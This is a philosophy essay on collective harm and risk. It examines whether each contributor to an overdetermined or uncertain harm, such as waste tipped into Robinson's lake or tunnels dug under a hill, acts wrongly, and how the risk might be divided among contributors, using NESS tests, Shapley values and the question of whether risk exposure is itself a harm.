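Barry and Øverland think that joining in is easier to justify when the harm will happen anyway. Tom may then tip his load into the lake to save somebody else's life, even if he is very likely to be one of Robinson's killers, but he may not do so if Robinson would otherwise have lived. They don't think that every benefit is enough to justify joining in. It would be wrong of Tom to tip his load to help Alice tidy her garden, even if fifteen loads were enough to flood the island and his chance of being in the set were only 15/51. If he digs up something valuable, they think he should share it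 with Robinson or Robinson's relatives.

The objection's strength depends on how the harm comes about. If a million people shoot and one bullet kills, each person's chance of being the killer is one in a million. But if a million people each add a load of waste to a lake, and all of it is there when the lake floods, each person's chance of being part of the cause equals the chance of the flood. On this proposal, the severity of the outcome also matters, so even a small chance of helping to drown a town may count for a great deal.

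The third objection, that it is unclear why being in the actual set is wrong at all, is harder to answer. It may be wrong for fifty-one people to drown Robinson together, but it doesn't follow that each of them acts wrongly. Tom didn't leave Robinson worse off than he would otherwise have been, because Robinson would have drowned anyway. Tom may have changed the details, perhaps by making Robinson die a few minutes earlier. But the article also describes Mary, who goes for drives in the desert in a large car. The gases from one drive scatter around the world and, at most, make a great many people imperceptibly thirstier during a drought. If being part of the cause is wrong because it changes the details, Mary has done almost nothing wrong.

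Barry and Øverland could defend their view without relying on details. They hold that a person does harm when an unbroken physical process leads from the person's act to the injury, and they could say that helping to kill a man matters in itself. They also doubt that having many partners makes a contributor less responsible. If it takes all fifty-one loads to drown Robinson, and everybody knows this, each person may be as much to blame as a lone killer. But each person in that example could have saved him, so it can't show that contributing matters when no single person could have saved the victim.

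Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues against a different theory with a case that makes this difficulty worse. Villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You get into the water to rescue him, and your body raises the level by an amount too small to matter. If the rescue fails, the water you displaced was part of what rose over his head. It is hard to believe that this gave you even a weak reason to stay on the bank. Simply being part of the physical process doesn't seem to be what makes Tom's act wrong.

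The same problem arises when the harm is uncertain. If being one of fifty-one superfluous killers is not wrong, then neither is taking a one-in-ten chance of becoming one.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks that philosophers have treated two problems as one. In the first, people can still avoid a bad outcome if enough of them act differently, but no single act seems to matter. In the second, the harm is inevitable, and the question is why anybody should mind being part of its cause. An example of the second is Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research that somebody else will take if he refuses. Tom is in a similar position when he knows that fifty others will flood the island whatever he does. A catastrophe that may never happen looks more like the first problem, which is the one Nefsky tries to solve.

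Nefsky's main example comes from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people at its edge each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men, who will share it equally. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little for him to feel. Kagan argues that some added amount must make a noticeable difference, since a man who never felt any change would feel the same after a full pint as he did before the first drop. Nefsky thinks that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference but can help anyway. In her short essay *The Problem of Collective Impact*, she discusses people who vote because they want their candidate to win. They think a vote makes some progress towards victory, and she conjectures that they are not imagining an election decided by one ballot.

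Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, separates her account into four conditions. An act could help to bring about an outcome if and only if, at the time of the act:

1. the act could be part of what causes the outcome;
2. the outcome may occur;
3. the outcome may fail to occur;
4. it may fail to occur at least partly because there are too few acts of that kind.

If the outcome would be good, this gives a person a reason to act, and if it would be bad, a reason not to.

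The fourth condition excludes useless contributions. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo retells Nefsky's example of a driver whose parking meter is paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. The driver adds more coins anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and leave her alone, so the extra coins are part of the reason she gets no ticket. She might still have got one for parking over the line, but not for an unpaid meter, so the extra coins did not help.

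On Robinson's lake, the answer depends on when Tom arrives. If he comes early in the autumn, when there is little waste in the water, the island could still either flood or stay dry, and it could stay dry because too few people tip in their waste. His load could help to cause the flood, so he has a reason to keep it at home. This remains true even if the winter turns out dry, because the conditions concern what was possible when he acted.

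If Tom comes last, there are already fifty loads in the lake. The flood may still not happen, but only if there is no storm. Tom's load is like the extra coins in the meter. On Nefsky's account, he has no reason to hold back, because it must be uncertain whether there will be enough acts of the relevant kind, as well as whether the harm will happen. Barry and Øverland would say that even when he comes last, Tom has the same one-in-ten chance of being part of the cause as anybody else.

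Nefsky doesn't think such reasons make each act wrong. She argues that people have an obligation to refrain from driving and flying often enough, rather than on every occasion. An obligation of this kind fits a lifetime of small emissions better than the case of a man with a single load of waste.

### What is the point of such helping?

Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky has identified a reason to help. He replaces the other 9,999 people at the edge of the desert with machines, each as likely to release a pint as the person it replaces. Machines don't act, so a lack of acts by them can't be why the men go thirsty, and Nefsky's fourth condition seems to fail. Her account would then imply that you have no reason to add your pint, even if everyone else on earth were dying in the desert, although your pint would do what it did before and the odds are the same.

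Nefsky could count any water in the cart, whether or not somebody put it there. But if she does, her conditions seem to give you a reason to add your pint in another of Fanciullo's cases, where he suspects most people would see no point in adding it. In that case, a single machine will release either 9,999 pints or none. If it releases them, nobody will notice your pint, and if it doesn't, your pint will do no good.

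In a third variation, the other people don't want to help, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may accidentally spill their water into the cart. Spilling is something they do, so on Nefsky's account you have as much reason to add your pint as you had among willing donors. Fanciullo finds this less plausible. He thinks that if it matters who or what the other contributors are, it must be because of what they intend. He admits that he is appealing to intuition and that the argument isn't decisive.

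The machines are the more troubling case for uncertain harms, because natural processes often contribute to such harms. If the other fifty loads might slide into the lake from a loose hillside, Robinson could be in the same danger as with fifty gardeners. It would be strange if Tom had a reason to be careful when the other loads might come from gardeners but not when they might come from a hillside.

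Gunnemyr raises a different difficulty, about what counts as an act of the same kind. Suppose your pint contains sand. You would still be pouring your pint into the cart, and if enough people pour in their pints, the men's thirst will end. We can exclude the sand by describing the act as pouring in a pint of *water*, but narrow descriptions can excuse too much. The owner of an antique steam car could say that there are too few steam cars in the world to affect the climate. Choosing the right description seems to require already knowing which acts contribute, which is what the account was meant to determine.

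### Bringing an outcome closer

Gunnemyr and his co-author Caroline Touborg replace helping with what they call *security*. The security of an outcome that occurs is measured by how different things would have had to be for it not to occur. If the outcome doesn't occur, the measure is how different things would have had to be for it to occur, and an act makes the outcome more secure by reducing that difference. An act can therefore do something towards a harm that never happens, even though nobody has caused that harm.

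On their account, you have a reason to choose one available act over another if it would make the better of two incompatible outcomes more secure, and the worse one less secure, than the other act would. To judge how close an outcome is, they consider only possibilities relevant to someone deciding what to do, which are normally the different combinations of choices the people involved could make.

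Suppose that it takes 9,000 pints to end the men's thirst completely, and that 6,000 other people each add a pint to the cart. Your pint won't be enough to end the thirst completely, but if you add it, only 2,999 more people would have had to do the same, instead of 3,000. Gunnemyr and Touborg think that bringing the good outcome closer in this way gives you a reason to add your pint.

The security account also avoids a mistake that Gunnemyr finds in Nefsky's account. Two friends want to have lunch together but forgot to say where, and both have gone to the more distant of their two usual restaurants. Nefsky's conditions imply that each still has a reason to go to the nearer one, because they could have met there. The security account implies that neither has such a reason, because the other friend isn't there.

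The account is less successful on Robinson's lake. In a stormy winter, with the weather held fixed, twelve of the fifty-one would have had to stay at home to save Robinson. Without Tom's load, eleven others would have been enough. Tom made the drowning more secure, so he had a reason not to tip in his load. In a dry winter, if the shovellers' choices are the only possibilities that count, Robinson survives whatever they choose, and nobody's load brings his death any closer.

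Adding the weather to the possibilities doesn't help here. Gunnemyr and Touborg allow such additions, and they respond to Fanciullo's machines by saying that your pint matters if what each machine might do is one of the possibilities that count. But once the weather is added, the nearest flood is one in which a storm comes, and the storm would be enough with or without Tom's load. His load would have brought the flood closer only if fewer than forty others had tipped in theirs. So Tom had a reason to hold back if the winter was going to be stormy and none if it was going to be dry, although he had to decide in the autumn.

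Gunnemyr and Touborg might not mind, since they are describing the reasons that all the relevant facts give a person, whether or not the person knows those facts. They also assume for simplicity that the laws of nature are deterministic, and they are not trying to measure risk. We can't infer how likely Robinson was to drown from the number of people who would have had to stay at home.

The result changes, however, if the outcome is Robinson's danger instead of his death. He was in danger that winter whatever the weather did. Twelve people would have had to stay at home to keep him out of danger, or only eleven if Tom had never come. On the security account, Tom therefore had a reason to hold back in both winters, provided that a one-in-ten chance of drowning is something people can bring about.

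## The view that people contribute to the risk itself

A sufficient-set account applies only to outcomes that have come about. Robinson's danger had come about by January, so we can ask who contributed to "the probability that Robinson drowns this winter is at least one in ten" instead of who contributed to "Robinson drowns".

### A sufficient set for a one-in-ten chance

On this view, an act contributes to a risk of level *r* if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient to make the probability of the harm at least *r*. A set is sufficient if the probability is at least *r* whatever the other contributors do.

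Given the usual winter weather, forty loads of waste are enough to give Robinson a one-in-ten chance of drowning, and thirty-nine are not. Tom's shovelling is therefore a NESS condition of the danger, as is that of each of the other fifty shovellers, and the answer to his excuse is the same as it was for the drowning.

The answer stays the same in spring. The fifty-one contributed to a danger whether or not the storm comes, and if it comes, they also contributed to a death. Tom and Tim, at their two lakes, did the same thing in January, and only the later results differ. It also makes sense to charge the shovellers for draining the lakes, because they made the lakes dangerous.

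An example from the philosopher David Lewis shows why it helps to distinguish the two outcomes. Somebody plants unreliable bombs on two aeroplanes. The first explodes and the second doesn't, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline Bomb Disaster". The second bomb made such a headline more likely but did not cause it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, take this as a reason not to define a cause as whatever raises the probability of its effect. On the risk view, the second bomb had no part in the headline, but it did endanger the passengers on its plane, and whoever planted it contributed to that danger.

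Only some of this view is in print. Wright supplied the test, and for a time he also thought that exposure to a risk could be an injury. Computer science has a precedent for treating a level of probability as the outcome. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (Debbi 2016) considers systems that behave partly by chance, such as network protocols. An engineer requires the probability of some failure to be no higher than, say, 0.5. Debbi's method looks for a small set of possible paths to the failure whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. In his example, three paths with probabilities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15 add up to 0.6. Even if the failure never happens, a feature of the model is a cause of the excess if changing it would bring the total back within the limit, either on its own or after certain other features had changed.

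Debbi's definition of a cause is related to the NESS test but not identical to it. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the NESS test but apply it only to outcomes that a group's choices guarantee. For outcomes that depend on chance, they divide the probability instead. Applying the NESS test to a level of risk, and then using it to judge what people have done to one another, is a reconstruction that goes beyond what any of these writers defends.

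### Ten teams and a hill

Suppose that ten mining teams are at work on a hill above a village, and that the disaster would be a landslide.

In the first version, each team's blasting has an independent 1 per cent chance of setting off the landslide. The joint risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.56 per cent. If one team stopped, the risk would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.65 per cent. Each team is therefore a difference-maker, adding 0.91 percentage points to the risk. Each is also a NESS condition of the 9.56 per cent risk, since the risk is that high only if all ten teams blast.

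In the second version, the blasting is harmless but the tunnels weaken the hill. With fewer than four tunnels, the hill would survive any earthquake. With four or more, a moderate earthquake would bring it down, and there is a 10 per cent chance of one before the mine closes. Each of the ten teams has dug a tunnel. If any one team had not, the risk would still be 10 per cent, so no single team makes a difference to it and the risk is overdetermined. But any four tunnels are sufficient for a 10 per cent risk and three are not, so each team is a NESS condition of the risk. Each team belongs to 84 of the 210 possible groups of four.

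Barry and Øverland would look instead at the chance that each team will turn out to have helped bury the village. Suppose that exactly four of the tunnels would cave in during an earthquake and bring down the hill, and that each tunnel is equally likely to be among them. Each team's chance is then 10 per cent × 4/10, or 4 per cent. But whether a team has helped make the hill dangerous is not a matter of chance, because its tunnel is already there.

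The third version goes back to the blasting, but now the mine's owner would replace any team that left with another just as careless. Each team can again say that the risk would have been the same without it, but for a different reason. The other tunnels in the second version exist, whereas the substitute team in the third is at home and has not blasted anything, so its blasting can't belong to a set of *actual* conditions. The ten teams on the hill are all still necessary for the 9.56 per cent risk.

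| Version | Joint risk | Joint risk after one team leaves | Each team's chance of becoming part of the cause | Is each team a NESS condition of the joint risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent blasts | 9.56% | 8.65% | About 1% | Yes |
| Four tunnels are enough | 10% | 10% | 4% | Yes |
| Independent blasts, with replacements | 9.56% | 9.56% | About 1% | Yes |

A replaceable team can still contribute, but being replaceable affects what it could achieve by leaving. If the substitute had a 2 per cent chance of setting off the landslide, a team that left on principle would raise the joint risk to 10.48 per cent.

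### Whether a probability can have causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a disagreement about whether causes and effects are events or facts. Brutus's stabbing of Caesar is an event, which happened in the Senate on the Ides of March, whereas the fact that Brutus stabbed Caesar is abstract and has no location. If a probability is at least one in ten, that seems to be a fact rather than an event, so nobody can have caused it if only events have causes.

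The natural reply is that the teams caused something concrete, a weakened hill, which has a 10 per cent chance of falling given how often earthquakes occur. The link between the hill's condition and that probability may not be causal, but this hardly matters. Someone who pours water into a glass can make it more than half full, even though its being more than half full isn't a separate event from the water being there. Anyone who still objects can say that people contribute to a risk by contributing to the physical condition it depends on. This reply doesn't work if the risk depends only on what people know.

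A probability also depends on when it is assessed. Northcott, a philosopher of science, notes that the chance of an event, worked out after the fact, is trivially zero or one, depending on whether the event happened. In April, the chance that Robinson's island flooded during the dry winter is zero. That doesn't make the January chance zero, and the January chance is the one the shovellers contributed to.

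### Choosing the level

The value of *r* is more troublesome. Suppose that only two teams are blasting, one with a 9 per cent chance of setting off a landslide and the other with a 1 per cent chance. The joint risk is 9.91 per cent. If *r* is 1 per cent, the small team contributes, since its own blasting is enough to reach that level. If *r* is 5 per cent, it doesn't, because the large team reaches that level alone and the small team can't. If *r* is 9.5 per cent, it contributes again, because reaching that level takes both teams. In a legal dispute, the small team would therefore have reason to argue for 5 per cent and the villagers for 9.5.

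A similar choice arises in *Probabilistic causes in Markov chains* (2021), which defines a cause as a set of partial histories of a system after which the probability of some effect is at least a threshold *p*. Several different causes may qualify at the same threshold, as the paper acknowledges. One use for the definition is in designing monitors that warn of trouble, and the paper recommends a lower threshold for more critical events. Lowering the threshold for this reason is reasonable for an alarm, but it would be strange if the number of people living in the village affected whether the small team helped to endanger it.

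Sometimes *r* is fixed in advance, as when a regulator has set a limit and wants to know who pushed the risk over it. Otherwise, one could set *r* at the joint risk the villagers actually face, here 9.91 per cent, and both teams then contribute. Anything necessary for a risk of 9.91 per cent affects how likely the village is to disappear, and if it affects this only slightly, it is a slight contribution. Setting *r* this way may look like the trick of describing an injury in so much detail that the victim's hat becomes necessary to it, but the hat had no effect on how badly the victim was hurt.

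Setting *r* at the joint risk leaves some people out, though. Suppose one team digs a deep tunnel, which makes the hill vulnerable to any moderate or severe earthquake, and another digs a shallow tunnel, which makes it vulnerable only to a severe one. The chance of an earthquake that is at least moderate is 10 per cent, and the chance of a severe one is 1 per cent. The deep tunnel is sufficient for the entire 10 per cent risk, so the shallow one is not a NESS condition of a risk that high. But the shallow tunnel alone is sufficient for a 1 per cent risk, and in a severe earthquake either tunnel would be enough to bring down the hill.

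It seems better, then, to count people as contributors if they pass the test at any level above zero, and to say which level. The shallow team contributed to a risk of at least 1 per cent, but not to a risk of 10 per cent. A man whistling in the village did not contribute to a risk at any level.

### Latecomers

In the second version of the mining case, suppose that the teams arrive one after another. The fourth tunnel raises the risk from zero to 10 per cent, and the next six do not raise it further. Yet the tenth tunnel and any three others are sufficient for a 10 per cent risk, so the tenth team counts as a contributor. This seems unfair to the tenth team, which may feel it is in the same position as Tom when he tips in his waste after Robinson is dead.

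One alternative is to measure each person's contribution by how much risk their act adds when it occurs. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) includes a measure of this kind, based on how much people increase the "guaranteed likelihood" of a bad outcome. On that measure, the fourth team would be responsible for the whole 10 per cent and the first three for none of it. That is hard to accept, because all four dug the same sort of tunnel and the hill would be safe if any one of them had not dug.

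A better reply is that a risk, unlike a death, lasts over time. The tenth team did not help make the hill dangerous in the first place, but whether the hill is dangerous in January depends on the tunnels in it in January, including the tenth. If the owner filled in the first six, the hill would still be dangerous, and the tenth tunnel would be one of the four responsible. The tenth tunnel also makes the danger harder to remove, because the owner would now have to fill in seven tunnels instead of six to make the hill safe. In Gunnemyr's terms, the tenth team made the danger more secure.

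The test excludes some superfluous additions. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, retell a case of Nefsky's in which three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine. Granola bars cost four dollars each, and the machine gives no change. The first person has a five-dollar note, the second a ten-dollar note and the third only a quarter. The two notes together buy three bars, and either note alone buys one or two. Adding the quarter never buys another bar, so it is not a necessary part of any set sufficient to buy a given number of bars. The tenth tunnel is different because it can replace any other tunnel.

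Nye, Youngman and Williams would still raise a version of the tenth team's complaint. They distinguish *dependence* measures of helping, which track a person's chance of making a difference, from *production* measures, which don't. The sufficient-set test is closer to a production measure. They argue that people need a dependence measure to work out where their efforts are worth most, for example whether to spend an evening canvassing before a close election or arguing with strangers on social media. If the tenth team knows that the other nine tunnels are there to stay, its staying away has no expected benefit, so on their view it has no reason of this kind to stay away.

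A defender of the risk view can accept this, since whether a team has helped to endanger a village is a different question from how much good it would have done by staying at home. But the defender, like a defender of the previous view, must then explain why contributing matters when it makes no difference.

### When the evidence changes

Suppose now that risk means probability relative to the available evidence. In January, that evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of a landslide. In February, a geologist publishes a survey showing that the hill is firmer than anyone thought, and the chance drops to 1 per cent. It would be odd to say that the teams have stopped contributing to most of the risk, since nobody has filled in a tunnel.

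It is worse if her survey contains bad news. Suppose the evidence supported a 1 per cent probability before she published and supports 10 per cent afterwards. Her survey is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the evidence-relative probability to be at least 10 per cent, so she would count as having helped to endanger the village by publishing her discovery of the danger.

To avoid this, we have to choose a body of evidence first and keep it fixed while varying the acts. We then ask which tunnels are necessary for the probability to be at least 10 per cent *given that evidence*. The survey is part of the evidence, so it is not one of the acts being tested. New evidence changes our estimate of what the teams did, much as a better map changes our estimate of how far somebody walked last week. Different purposes may require different evidence. To judge how careless the teams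 were, we would use what they could have known when they dug, but to decide whether to evacuate the village, we would use everything known now.

The alternative is to use a chance that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. The problem raised earlier was that if the weather was already settled in January, Robinson's objective chance of drowning seemed to be either zero or one. Kaiserman (2016) suggests a solution in *Cause and Context*. He uses objective chances without assuming that the world is indeterministic. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, he says, whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic, and physicists rely on such probabilities in statistical mechanics. He also treats causal claims as relative to the facts that speakers hold fixed.

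We can assess Robinson's chance of drowning by holding fixed the lake, the island and where everybody's waste went, and leaving the weather open. On that basis, his chance was one in ten even if no storm was ever coming. The man whose ditch drained into a bog contributed nothing to that chance, so this kind of chance explains why Tom should help pay for draining the lake and the other man need not.

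A drawback of this view is that somebody has to choose which facts to hold fixed. In the version of the case with a forgotten drain, for example, the shovellers contributed to no risk if we hold the drain fixed, and to a one-in-ten risk if we don't.

### Raising a risk and lowering it

Suppose that one of the ten teams in the first version brings a monitoring system that halves the other nine teams' chances of setting off a landslide, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent each. Its own blasting still carries a 1 per cent chance. The joint risk is 5.37 per cent, and without this team it would be 8.65 per cent. The team has therefore made the village safer, but if it had installed the system and not blasted, the risk would be only 4.41 per cent.

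The philosopher Hitchcock discusses a golfer who slices her ball, which then bounces off a tree and into the cup. Hitchcock points out that instead of slicing the ball, she might have hit it squarely, hooked it to the left, barely nicked it or missed it altogether. The slice lowered the chance of a hole-in-one compared with a clean shot, but raised it compared with a miss. Similarly, the team with the monitoring system lowered the risk compared with staying at home, but raised it compared with installing the system and putting its explosives away.

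Braham and van Hees exclude such cases by disallowing what they call "perverse" strategies, such as a firm pouring a toxin and its antidote into a river at the same time. This simplifies their mathematics by ensuring that a set of acts sufficient for an outcome remains sufficient when other acts are added. The risk view can't make the same exclusion, because people who create dangers often take precautions against them.

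Proponents of this view can ask which acts contribute to the risk instead of which people do. With the monitoring system in place, all ten teams' blasting is necessary for the 5.37 per cent risk, so the tenth team's blasting contributes to it, but that team's monitoring doesn't. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also attributes risk to each agent's actions at each moment.

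A single verdict on the team depends on what we compare it with. One of the measures in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* treats contribution as negligence and subtracts the lowest risk the agent could have achieved. If the other nine teams carry on regardless, the lowest risk this team could have left the village with is 4.41 per cent, so it is responsible for the remaining 0.96 percentage points. That seems about right if the team could have brought its instruments and left its explosives behind. But if it could only pay for the instruments by mining, it did not have that option, and the figure would fall to zero.

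### Dividing the risk

Suppose the villagers decide to prop up the hill and want to bill each team according to how much of the risk it contributed. When the teams are all alike, the obvious answer is to divide the risk equally, so in the second version each of the ten would be responsible for one percentage point. Dividing the risk is harder when the teams differ.

Braham and van Hees propose measuring a person's share of the causation by counting the sufficient sets to which that person's act is *critical*, then dividing by the total of these counts for everybody. An act is critical to a sufficient set if the set would not be sufficient without it. Their example is a committee vote, but the method works equally well with tunnels. Suppose that one large team has dug enough to make the hill vulnerable by itself, and that any three of four small teams would also be enough. All five have dug,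 and the risk is 10 per cent. The large team is critical to eleven sets, in which it is alone, with any one small team, or with any two. Each small team is critical to the three sets in which it joins two other small teams without the large team. The total is 11 + (4 × 3), or 23. The large team's share is 11/23 and each small team's is 3/23, or about 4.8 and 1.3 percentage points of the risk respectively.

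Braham and van Hees also consider counting only *minimal* sets, which have no unnecessary members, but this gives absurd results. The large team could endanger the village on its own, yet it would get the smallest bill because it belongs to only one minimal set, consisting of itself, while each small team belongs to three.

They treat large quantities as bundles of smaller acts. If one firm tips two litres of toxin into a river, another tips half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish, they count each half-litre as a separate act. Any two half-litres are sufficient, so the first firm's share is 4/5 and the second's is 1/5. They therefore side with Wright against Puppe on whether Tom contributes when a building firm has already tipped enough to flood the island.

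Kaiserman measures something else, which is how close each contributor came to being sufficient alone. For a set of causes C₁ to Cₙ that together cause an effect E, the contribution of any one of them, Cᵢ, is:

P(E given Cᵢ) ÷ [P(E given C₁) + … + P(E given Cₙ)]

In Kaiserman's example, the four members of a company's committee vote unanimously not to replace old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes, the others have one each, and three votes are enough. If each member had a 50 per cent chance of voting this way, the probability of the injury is 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given any other member's. The chair and one other member are a sufficient set, within which the chair contributed 58 per cent and the other member 42 per cent. The three ordinary members are also a sufficient set, within which each contributed a third. Kaiserman gives separate figures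 for each sufficient set and doesn't combine them into a total.

Both measures apply only to effects that have come about. Kaiserman's measure is undefined if nothing was caused, so it can't divide up a drowning that never happened, though it can divide up a danger if a danger is an effect. The formula then requires the probability that a *risk* will reach a certain level, given that one team digs. This quantity is clumsy but makes sense, since it depends on how likely the other teams are to dig. In the second version of the mining case, if all the teams were equally likely to dig, each contributed a quarter to every group of four it belonged to.

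Computer scientists often use a third method, the *Shapley value* from game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the risk when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the first version of the mining case, the first team to join adds 1 percentage point and the last adds 0.91. Each team's average is 0.956, and the ten averages add up to the joint risk of 9.56 per cent. The marginal risks add up to only 9.14, because they leave out cases where two or more teams would each have set off the landslide.

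Mu and Najib apply the method to two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction. They will collide unless at least one of them stops. If the first car brakes, it has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 60 per cent chance. Even if both brake, there is a 12 per cent chance of a crash, which Mu and Najib assign to nobody. If neither brakes, a crash is certain, which leaves 88 percentage points to divide. The first car gets 64 of them and the second gets 24, because braking would have been more effective in the first car.

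*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) also sets aside a background share, for people who have already fallen ill after both smoking and exposure to asbestos. This share is the risk with neither factor divided by the risk with both. By the same method, if the hill had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing before anyone dug and has a 10 per cent chance now, a fifth of the current risk is not attributable to anyone.

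These methods can disagree even in simple cases. With one large team and four small ones, the Shapley value gives the large team 6 percentage points of the risk and each small team 1, while Braham and van Hees's count gives 4.8 and 1.3. Braham and van Hees object to one of the assumptions behind the Shapley value, about what the shares should be when two situations merge into one. But it is hard to think of any fact about the hill that could show which division is correct.

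Dividing a fixed total has a deeper problem. If twenty teams dig instead of ten, each team's share of the 10 per cent risk falls from one percentage point to half a point, even though each team digs the same tunnel and the village is in the same danger. In *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) argue that adding independent causes should never reduce anyone's contribution. If two companies each dump enough poison in a river to wipe out a species of fish, neither becomes less responsible when a third company does the same. Thinking otherwise commits what Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy", the mistake of assuming that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them.

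Some people have the opposite intuition. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern think that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 result. Debbi uses their measure, which is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other changes needed to make the act critical. In the second version of the mining case, six other teams would have to be removed before any one team became critical, so each team's degree of responsibility is 1/7. With twenty teams, it would be 1/17. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest that such intuitions are about excuses. When everybody is doing something, it seems normal and is harder to resist, which may make a person less to blame without making their contribution smaller.

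Kaiserman's figure of a quarter doesn't have this problem, since it takes four tunnels to make the hill dangerous however many there are. But the quarters don't add up to the joint risk, so they can't be used to split a bill. Braham and van Hees, whose shares do add up, don't equate a share with responsibility, since someone whose act was only part of the cause may still be fully responsible for the result. If propping up the hill costs a fixed sum, twenty teams can each pay half as much as ten would, but it doesn't follow that each of the twenty did half as much to the village.

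## Whether being exposed to a risk is a harm

If living below a weakened hill is already bad for the villagers, the mining teams have harmed them even before any landslide. Likewise, if spending a winter in danger of drowning is itself a harm to Robinson, he was harmed even in the dry winter, and Tom's load was a NESS condition of that harm. Someone who thinks that nobody contributes to anything until a harm occurs could still agree that Tom contributed to this one. If exposure is not a harm, Tom may have contributed to a risk, but it is less clear what Robinson has to complain about.

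In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe uses the name *Risk Harm Thesis* for the claim that imposing a risk of harm can itself be a harm. He thinks the thesis, if true, would matter in at least three ways. First, we would have a reason not to endanger people besides the fact that they might get hurt. Second, far more people would have a claim to compensation, since many people believe that only those who have suffered a harm should receive it. Third, some philosophers hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and they could more easily object to a pure risk if it can harm the person who bears it.

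Most philosophers in this debate use Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Feinberg distinguished *ulterior* interests, such as a successful career, from *welfare* interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever their goals are. To show that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, one has to find an interest that the exposure sets back even when the eventual harm never happens.

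### Fear, sandbags and lost sleep

Such an interest is easy to find if Robinson learns about the danger in November. He loses sleep, spends his savings on sandbags and spends Christmas with a cousin he dislikes. These are realized harms, and a sufficient-set account applies to them as it does to any other harm.

But distress and lost sleep are harms that the risk leads to, and the thesis is that the risk is a harm in itself. A false rumour about the lake would have kept Robinson awake just as much. If he thinks his chance of drowning is one in two when it is really one in ten, much of his distress comes from the mistake. If nobody tells him about the risk, he feels no distress about it.

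If we count only the people who cause distress, we can also leave out people who contributed to the risk. Suppose Robinson is frightened only because he can see thirty of the shovellers from his window. The other twenty-one did not contribute to his fear, even though they contributed as much to his danger.

Anyone who thinks the danger harmed Robinson while he slept soundly must therefore identify a harm he could suffer without noticing. A woman whose accountant is secretly stealing from her, for example, is worse off before she looks at her bank statement. But she has lost money, and it is harder to say what Robinson lost by being in danger.

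### An unwanted danger

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have an interest in avoiding risks they don't want, and that inflicting such a risk lowers the victim's welfare. On Rowe's account of Finkelstein's reasoning, people prefer not to face a chance of harm, other things being equal. Getting what they prefer benefits them and failing to get it harms them, so a chance of harm is itself a harm. In Finkelstein's example, passengers fly in a plane whose engine somebody has neglected to repair. They would rather fly in a sound plane, and she thinks they have been harmed even if they land safely.

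Finkelstein thinks that only an objective risk can harm the person exposed to it, and she measures that risk by how often people in the same situation come to harm. Rowe objects by asking when the harm occurs. Suppose Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to fire a gun at Adam, who suspects nothing, if it draws ball 13. The harm would have to occur when Beth presses the button and the balls start to tumble, because there is no risk before then and the outcome is settled once a ball is drawn. Now suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, can tell that ball 13 will not come up. Someone who was looking after Adam's interests and knew of this prediction would not pay anything to remove the risk. Rowe takes this to show that the tumbling balls do Adam no harm.

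One could object that nobody can make such predictions, and that the risk is harmful because of our ignorance. Rowe replies that the harm would then depend on what people know, so the risk would no longer be objective.

The timing is less of a puzzle in Robinson's case. His danger began when there was enough waste in the lake and ended in the spring, much as an illness begins and ends. The predictor is a harder problem. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, tries to solve it by redefining objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as it is possible to be. If a perfect predictor is possible, this reasoner would also know that ball 13 won't come up, so the probability of Adam's death was zero. Adam then faced no risk, and the example can't show that risks are harmless. If a perfect predictor isn't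 possible, Adam may have been at risk, and Rowe has given no reason why Adam's guardian would refuse to pay.

Stefánsson compares a probability of this kind to the temperature. Facts about the world determine both, and either can make it unsafe for a woman to go for a run, whether or not she knows it. His own example is a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under stress. She never experiences that stress or learns of the condition.

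His reply works, but it may leave very few harmful risks. If the dry winter was predictable in autumn, Robinson again faced no such risk. On Kaiserman's account of chance, he did face one, but Rowe can then reuse the example of the guardian, who has seen a reliable forecast and would pay nothing to drain the lake.

It is also unclear how much a guardian's willingness to pay would prove. Suppose that Robinson's guardian, who is risk-neutral about money, would pay £500,000 to save him from certain drowning and £50,000 to remove a one-in-ten chance of it. The chance of drowning accounts for the whole £50,000. If exposure to the risk were a further harm, removing it would be worth more, perhaps £51,000. But Robinson will never know that he was in danger, so it is hard to say what the extra £1,000 would buy him.

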